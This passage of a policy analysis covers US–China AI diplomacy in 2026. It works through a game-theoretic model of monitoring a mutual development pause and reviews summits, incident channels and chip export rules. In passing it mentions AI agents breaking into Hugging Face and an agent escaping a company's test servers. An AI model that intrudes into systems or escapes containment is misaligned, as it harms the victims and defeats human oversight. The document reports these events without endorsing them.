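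The minimum level of monitoring is a weak standard of safety, because a government that did cheat would succeed about two times in three. The agreement survives because a rational government would not try, which may not reassure a security adviser in Washington or Beijing. Reducing the chance of success to one in two would take 0.058 findings a month even at the start, slightly more than both countries would pay for. Reducing it to one in ten would take 0.19, more than three times what they would pay for.

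The threat to restart also has to be believable to deter cheating, and it may not be if a race is very dangerous. In Gan's example the threat is believable, because a country whose rival is cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by staying paused. But Gan chose milder risks for this game than those in the scenario behind it, where a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. With the scenario's own risks, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first rather stay paused than race, and because the rival would know this, no amount of monitoring would deter it. Once six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, the threat becomes believable, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If development at full speed carries only a 25 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the agreement is worth so little that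 it lasts only a few days.

### Why the time to respond runs out

An agreement that works when it is signed can later stop working even if neither country cheats. In Gan's example, compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause, while the gap between the two countries' best models stays the same. A follower that starts a secret programme in the second year has far more chips to run it on than it would have had in the first, so it catches up faster and the leader has less time to notice.

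| Months into the pause | Leader's response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, which Gan treats as the last date the two could agree to continue.

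A fixed standard for inspectors would fail for the same reason. Suppose the treaty required them to find any secret programme within a year. That would be barely fast enough if a country started cheating on the first day. If it started at month 12 and the inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the standard, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before the discovery.

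The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would continue |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
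| The follower copies less and does more of its own research (61 percent of its progress comes from copying, instead of 81) | 8.0 |
| The same, with 41 percent from copying | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never begins |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |

Halving the cost of monitoring has the largest benefit. The 31.8 months are close to the full 36-month pause in the example, and a side that cheated after that would not have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. So spending now on better inspection devices could matter more to an agreement than any of its terms.

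Each month the leader takes to restart its programme also shortens the time an agreement can last by about four months. The draft treaty requires an accused country to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. These deadlines therefore look sensible, but the accused country could cancel their benefit by vetoing inspections.

Equal safety research helps sustain the agreement by making the pause safer. Gan estimates that if the follower did as much safety research as the leader over a 36-month pause, the remaining risk of catastrophe would fall by about a third. In the game, this raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, so each country is less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. The agreement can then survive with a window of only 5.4 months. Checking the research would add to the cost of monitoring, and the benefit disappears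 if that cost rises by more than 27 percent. If the two governments already planned to inspect each other's data centres, they might be able to check both commitments on the same visits.

A slowdown is harder to sustain between rivals with similar capabilities. A follower that relies on copying slows down as it nears a leader that has stopped, but one with plenty of compute does not. If two countries are at the same level, either one takes the lead as soon as it cheats. An agreement between them can work only if a small lead is useless and cheating takes many months of secret work to produce a decisive advantage. In Gan's example, if a six-month lead were enough, no agreement could begin. This is a concern if Chinese models draw level, as Kimi K3 briefly seemed to do in web design. An agreement would become harder to sustain as the gap closed, but Beijing might not feel comfortable signing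 one until it had closed.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the cost of 27 and the values of survival and control as illustrations. The more reliable result is that the window shrinks whenever the follower's compute grows, and this barely depends on how fast AI advances. When Gan doubles the time AI takes to go from automating programming to surpassing human scientists, the last date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

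In the model, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a disaster in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced stage first, in month 39.6. So the shrinking window matters only if a country could do something decisive with a temporary lead, such as crippling its rival's networks. The 2026 hacking incidents make that easier to imagine than it was a few years ago.

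Other omissions could change the result in either direction. Governments that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more reason to keep it, while false alarms would make it more fragile. Even when the conditions hold, racing is also a stable outcome, because if each government expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, however good the inspectors are.

Month 18.9 is only loosely comparable with Plan A's five-year pause or the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind, because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate programming, whereas Plan A's begins much later, when AI reaches the level of top experts. But both of those longer pauses would have to outlast several doublings of compute. The draft treaty lets the council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year, so that nobody can stockpile enough for a quick breakout. In Gan's equations, the window shrinks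 only because the follower's compute grows, so a cap that kept that compute constant would stop the window shrinking.

Under Plan A, the world would go on building data centres while holding back improvements in training methods. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant would rather restrict chips heavily and let the methods improve slowly, and guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Gan's reasoning supports the participant, at least on how long the two countries could trust the arrangement.

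### Chips and copying inside the agreement

Supporters of insulation want officials to negotiate AI safety separately from chips. That may be possible for comparing test methods, but it looks close to impossible for a mutual pause, because the length of the response window depends on how many chips the follower has, how fast it gets more, and how quickly it copies the leader. The export control dispute is about the first two, and the dispute over distillation and theft is about the third.

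Slowing the follower lengthens the window at the start of a pause by one to three months. Slower copying helps most, as it did when the leader paused alone.

Slowing the follower extends an agreement by more than it extends one country's pause, and the ranking of the measures changes. With everything else in Gan's condition for cooperation held fixed, halving the speed of copying moves the last date on which cooperation holds from month 18.9 to about month 23. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter instead moves it to about month 24. If the follower's research capacity grows at half the normal rate, the agreement lasts until about month 27, when the scheduled restart is too close for cheating to be worthwhile. Copying matters most at the beginning. As chips accumulate, the follower could do more of the work itself, so limits on its compute matter more later. Chip limits may therefore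 be the better tool for a long agreement, although security in American laboratories was better for a country pausing alone.

The most obvious concession for Beijing to seek in return for a pause is an end to American chip controls, but granting it would give the follower more compute and make the agreement harder to keep. Deterring a follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Neither country would pay for that much at Gan's price for monitoring, but at half that price the agreement could start. So Washington could in principle offer more chips in return for closer inspection, a form of linkage in which the two governments would bargain over trade and safety together.

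The same calculation looks worse from Beijing. It implies that China should stay short of chips so that the Americans can feel secure while they pause, which is what Chinese strategists who distrust agreements with a stronger partner would expect to hear. The argument may well be correct, but a Chinese negotiator could not win support for it at home without getting something substantial in return.

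Under the draft treaty's trade rules, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, provided that the treaty's staff tracked each sale. Washington would have to give up much of its present policy on chip exports. The whole council would have to approve sales of chipmaking machines, weighing the risk that the buyer might build up an industry and then leave the treaty. Each of the two main members could block the other's purchases, but the veto would mainly help Washington because China depends more on foreign machines. The annual cap on chip production would also restrain the domestic chip industry that Beijing is trying to build.

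The draft treaty forbids sharing the most dangerous research, while Plan A would publish it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls Plan A an arms control deal at the most basic level and argues in its subtitle that "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Publishing everything would help inspectors by making it harder for a company to hide a breakthrough. It would also speed up diffusion from the leader to the follower, which shortens the window in Gan's model. Nobody has worked out which effect would be larger.

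A critic in the discussion of Plan A proposed a compromise in which only researchers with security clearances would see advanced methods, and Chinese officials would be constantly present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant asked what would happen if one of those laboratories found a way to build superintelligence with very few chips. Both governments would then know the method, and each could use it secretly. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad, and wanted the restrictions mainly to delay it. Such a discovery would probably end an agreement based on counting chips.

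### Inspections that give away secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020, as Gan summarises them, that arms control is rare because the openness needed to show compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Inspections thorough enough to prevent cheating may reveal what the country most needs to hide, while lighter ones can let the other side cheat. For example, an inspector who can prove that a data centre is obeying the rules may also learn how to build a better one.

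The draft treaty has this problem because its inspections could show each country how the other trains AI. For any medium-sized training run, the developer must give the treaty's staff supervised access to all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in person. The staff may not withhold from either government anything they learn. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away, but an expert can still learn from reading a rival's training code. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the plan's drawbacks, and they accept that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead in AI. They think the danger of extinction justifies both.

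A leak would weaken the agreement by raising the cost of monitoring, because each government would count the lost secrets as part of that cost. Gan's figure of 27 covers only resources, not secrets. In Gan's example, an agreement cannot begin if the cost exceeds 47, so there would be no deal if officials valued the lost secrets at even three-quarters of the cost of the inspections. Leaks from the leader to the follower are also a form of diffusion, so they would shorten the response window that the inspections were supposed to protect.

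Several methods might enforce or check limits without exposing code or model weights. Slow connections between chips prevent large training runs. An add-on security processor could report only whether a chip's work matched its owner's declaration. Inspectors could re-run sample jobs inside a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak, and they could test a model in a sealed part of a chip. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre a "tall order" and doubt that existing chips would keep a determined state out. Chinese engineers would also search any American-made security device for a hidden back door, and American engineers would do the same with a Chinese one.

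Military computers are the hardest case. The draft treaty would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, with fewer foreign inspectors and more automatic equipment. This might persuade the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army to accept the treaty, but a military data centre is also where a government would be most likely to hide a breakout. Scher and colleagues admit that different rules for different sites might strike some parties as unfair.

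Friedman doubts that monitoring devices could ever remove the need for trust. Both countries would still have to trust the initial declarations of how many chips exist, the monitoring hardware, the people who settle disputes, and each other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that verification cannot give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. These are fair objections to any claim that the system could run without trust, but they are weaker against an agreement that only needs to make cheating not worth the risk. Two governments that distrust each other can still accept such an agreement if both have checked the risks.

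The easiest measures to start with are those that reveal little, such as counting chips at declared civilian sites and limiting the connections between them. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, because earlier arms control developed that way. Each side could then learn what inspections expose before opening its best laboratories. But during a slow start, compute would grow and better methods would make smaller clusters dangerous, leaving inspectors with more to find.

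## What Washington and Beijing agreed on AI in 2026

Before 2026, the two governments had held one official round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI at summits in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

These meetings tested both arguments. Supporters of insulation would expect officials to be able to make progress on safety in the same weeks that they fight over chips, while their critics would expect the two sides to agree only on measures that require neither to give up any capability they compete over. Both can be true, and most of what happened in 2026 fits both.

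### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, while banks were rushing to fix software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the delegations were discussing guardrails for AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He said they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Both governments want this protection against misuse, and it sets neither back in the AI race.

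The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the official American summary of the visit, does not mention AI. It lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in Chinese purchases of American farm goods, and Chinese help with rare earth shortages. The evidence for the AI protocol is therefore Bessent's interview, and the AI passages in the September statements do not refer to the protocol.

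The presidents also created a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade, which covers "non-sensitive goods". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, this seems to leave AI, advanced chips, export controls and Taiwan "outside the room". In May, then, the two governments were protecting ordinary trade from the AI dispute, whereas supporters of insulation want to protect AI safety from the trade dispute.

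Analysts at Fudan University were more hopeful, and credited the meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. But the two governments did little to put the framework into practice until the autumn.

### Washington in September

American and Chinese officials met in New York to discuss AI on the weekend before Xi's state visit, about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese. The Americans proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

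China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, where the same delegations discussed tariff cuts and the two new boards. The ministry said follow-up work would continue under the trade mechanism.

Knight and Singer had recommended nearly the opposite, a small group of specialists shielded from swings in US–China relations. The new arrangement has one advantage over theirs, because the trade negotiators meet regularly and have direct access to their presidents, whereas the Geneva specialists met once. But AI safety now depends on people whose main job is bargaining over tariffs, and if the trade talks broke down, the AI talks would have no separate channel.

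After the summit, the two governments published almost identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. Each announced a dialogue to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also uses "AI" throughout.

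The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, not only for the far more capable systems that safety researchers call superintelligence. The dialogue is therefore not specifically about those systems, though its terms don't exclude them.

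Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear how serious an event would have to be, or what one side would tell the other. Bucknall and colleagues wanted rivals to settle those details first.

The American proposal covered only incidents that affect national security. In July, an American official could reasonably have treated the break-in at Hugging Face as an ordinary crime against a private company. A warning is most useful in the first days, when nobody yet knows how serious the incident is, and requiring officials to establish that first would often delay the warning.

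Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that the AI dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the presidents had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI together (Xinhua, 2026, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*). That aim is closer to Bessent's concern about terrorists than to Xi's public statements about keeping AI under human control, so the most specific goal that officials on both sides described was again protection against misuse.

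The summit's other results were also modest. The two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries and extended their trade truce by two months. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, called China's one-page statement light on details. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could help the relationship stay stable. That is a fair defence of starting small, because a working group can take up harder subjects later without a new summit to authorise it.

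### Shenzhen in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, before the next meeting, Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

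An exchange of testing practice would go further than a telephone line, because it could help each country find dangerous tendencies in its own models. It is also close to what Knight, Singer and Sheehan had asked for. It is unclear whether the exchange has started.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. They agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition.

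China's Foreign Ministry gave a less detailed account. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the ministry mentioned Xi's call to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump's call for cooperation, but no specific safety mechanism. The same day, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI.

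The most concrete result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He counted the agreement among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries Reuters' report of the interview.

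The understanding covers more than the 2024 statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. It rests on Bessent's interview, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent also described its scope inconsistently, applying the rule at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to "major" operations. The wider version would prevent a drone's computer from choosing a target alone, while the narrower one might require only that an officer approve the campaign in which the drone flies.

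Bessent said this agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That is a reasonable description of the rule itself, because both armies would accept the same limit, neither would have to build a weaker model, and both would be safer if a faulty system could not start a war. But he was exempting only this military rule from the rivalry, not AI safety as a whole. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

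The rule also deals mainly with accidents in war. It would limit the damage a misaligned system could do inside an army, since the system would need a person's approval to launch an attack, but it would do nothing about an agent that escaped from a company's test servers.

### What the outcomes cost, and whether pacing came up

The table lists the year's outcomes, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive in contested capability.

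| Outcome | Evidence for it | Cost in contested capability |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Written statements from both governments, September | None |
| Incident channel | Written statements from both governments, September | Almost none, though a careless warning could reveal an unrepaired flaw |
| Exchange of testing practice | Bessent's speech of 10 November | Very little if the two sides share methods and not results |
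| Protocol against non-state groups | Bessent's interview in May | Little, perhaps a delay or a restricted release for some models |
| Human involvement in major military action | Bessent's interview of 20 November | Some speed in battle, but no limit on what a model can do |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports of the Shenzhen meeting | Impossible to say until somebody specifies them |

The two measures that both governments put in writing also require the least of them, and neither would have slowed any company down. Only the military understanding would require either country to hold back something it might want to use against the other, and it is among the least documented items.

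No public account of the official agenda mentions pacing. The Center for American Progress had wanted the Americans to ask whether Beijing would consider it, but on the morning of the Washington summit Trump posted about leaving AI "exactly where it is", which suggested he did not favor a slowdown. Bessent had said in May that the administration did not want to "stifle innovation" and wanted both the most innovation and the highest level of safety. An official may have raised a slowdown in private, but nobody has disclosed it.

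On 23 September, the day before Trump and Xi met, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council about AI. Roytburg reports that Amodei wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

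Washington and Beijing started with the last item on Amodei's list, an alert system between them. They did not adopt the ban or the verification, which would have required each to accept limits and let the other check its compliance.

The counterargument predicts this pattern, but the pattern is only modest support for it. Diplomats usually start with the measures that require them to give up the least, whatever they intend to do later, and Sheehan's modest approach would have predicted the same list. A stronger test would need one government to propose a measure that meant giving up some capability, and the other to respond. The public record shows no such proposal from either government in 2026.

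### Chips and copying in the same weeks

The rivalry continued throughout. During the Beijing summit, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Bessent told CNBC that this was a matter for the Commerce Department and that he knew nothing about it. In the summer he suggested sanctions over Kimi K3, and in September the US government published its warning about Chinese distillation.

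Beijing also had grievances. According to Roytburg, Xi's main requests in Washington included looser chip controls. Afterwards Wang Yi said the United States should treat Chinese companies fairly. Pakistan, a founding member of an AI organisation that China launched in July, told the Security Council that governments must not use safety as a reason to deny others technology. Yet the announced terms of the dialogue and the incident channel do not cover chips or copying.

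The sharpest clash came on 16 November, just before Shenzhen, when the Trump administration issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. Export controls had restricted what Chinese companies could buy, but the companies could still train models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). The rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). China, Iran and Russia are among those countries.

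Buyers in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, though the systems of online retailers and social media companies are exempt. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards.

The Commerce Department published the rule but said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent's department was therefore leading the AI safety talks and had also helped write the chip restrictions released three days before the summit. A Chinese official who suspected Washington of using safety as cover for containment would have found this overlap hard to ignore.

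The timing may have had more to do with American politics than with the summit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned four days earlier over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. American authorities had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had also challenged Lutnick over chip sales at a White House meeting earlier in the month. Whatever the reason, nobody in the administration seems to have thought the summit important enough to postpone the rule.

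American officials prepared for a Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026), but the meeting went ahead. Several things may have made the rule easier for Beijing to tolerate. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that it does not take effect for 90 days, which means mid-February 2027. Chinese companies can still buy the H200 with a licence. Bessent said they had ordered few because China is trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

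Xi also had other reasons to keep the appointment. He was the host, and he wanted tariff cuts and a longer trade truce. The AI talks survived the chip dispute, but they were part of a larger package that both governments wanted to save, so their survival is weaker evidence of insulation than it first appears. The package held together in 2026, so there was no test of whether the talks could continue if the rest of it fell apart.

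Washington loosened chip sales around one summit and tightened them before another, but no public account connects either move to a promise about AI safety. Disputes over chips seem to have affected the talks mainly by limiting what they could cover. Officials agreed in writing to a telephone line, which they could set up without discussing chips. A mutual slowdown would have been much harder to discuss in the same week, because its terms would depend on how much compute China could get.

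The new rule affects those terms. In Gan's model, a mutual pause stays workable for longer when the follower's compute grows slowly, so the rule, if it works, might make a future agreement easier to sustain. But Washington adopted it with none in place, and Beijing would probably include its repeal among its conditions for an agreement.

### Talks that depend on the American lead

In his May interview, Bessent said that keeping the American lead in AI was "of utmost importance" and that this lead was why Beijing was interested in guardrails. Lawder reports that Bessent did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. Bessent added that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world".

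There is a sensible argument behind Bessent's remark. The leader meets new dangers first, so the follower can learn from talking to it. The follower is also exposed to systems it cannot yet build, as Chinese officials complained about Mythos. If China led, it would have less to learn and might see American requests for guardrails as an attempt to hold it back, as many Chinese commentators now see American safety proposals. Bessent did not spell out this reasoning or say whether Beijing or Washington would stay away if their positions were reversed.

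If the American lead makes the talks possible, though, Washington has to protect that lead to keep talking. That favours the kind of measures the two governments chose, which require them to give up almost nothing. It rules out an American slowdown that lets China catch up, but not a mutual pause that keeps the gap the same. Gan's results even suggest that such a pause would be easier to sustain with a gap than without one.

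Beijing has publicly rejected that bargain. Explaining what the presidents meant by building relations on "fairness" and "reciprocity", Wang Yi said that neither country should seek "unilateral absolute advantage" and that neither stands above the other. Bessent would cooperate because America is ahead, whereas Wang would cooperate only if being ahead gives neither country a higher standing. The two countries can share an incident channel without resolving this disagreement, since a warning is useful whoever sends it. They would have to resolve it to agree on a mutual slowdown, because the terms would have to state where each country stops.

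The events after May do not settle whether Bessent was right. After Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in some skills in July, the talks moved forward, from one official's remarks to commitments that both governments published. But the United States was still ahead, and the July intrusion had given both sides a new reason to talk, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if China drew level. In November Bessent was still insisting on the lead, even as he described the military understanding as separate from it.

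### Plans for Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit near Miami. The plans reported so far concern trade. The two governments have proposed lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce expires in January. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had already agreed in Shenzhen to cut the tariffs and keep the truce, but according to a later Reuters report in AsiaOne, both decisions are still to be made in Miami.

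The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan, so any further step on AI there would probably come from the two presidents' own meeting. The definition of an incident and the exchange of testing practice are both unfinished. The chip rule will still be two months from taking effect, which gives Beijing time to ask for changes and Washington something to trade.
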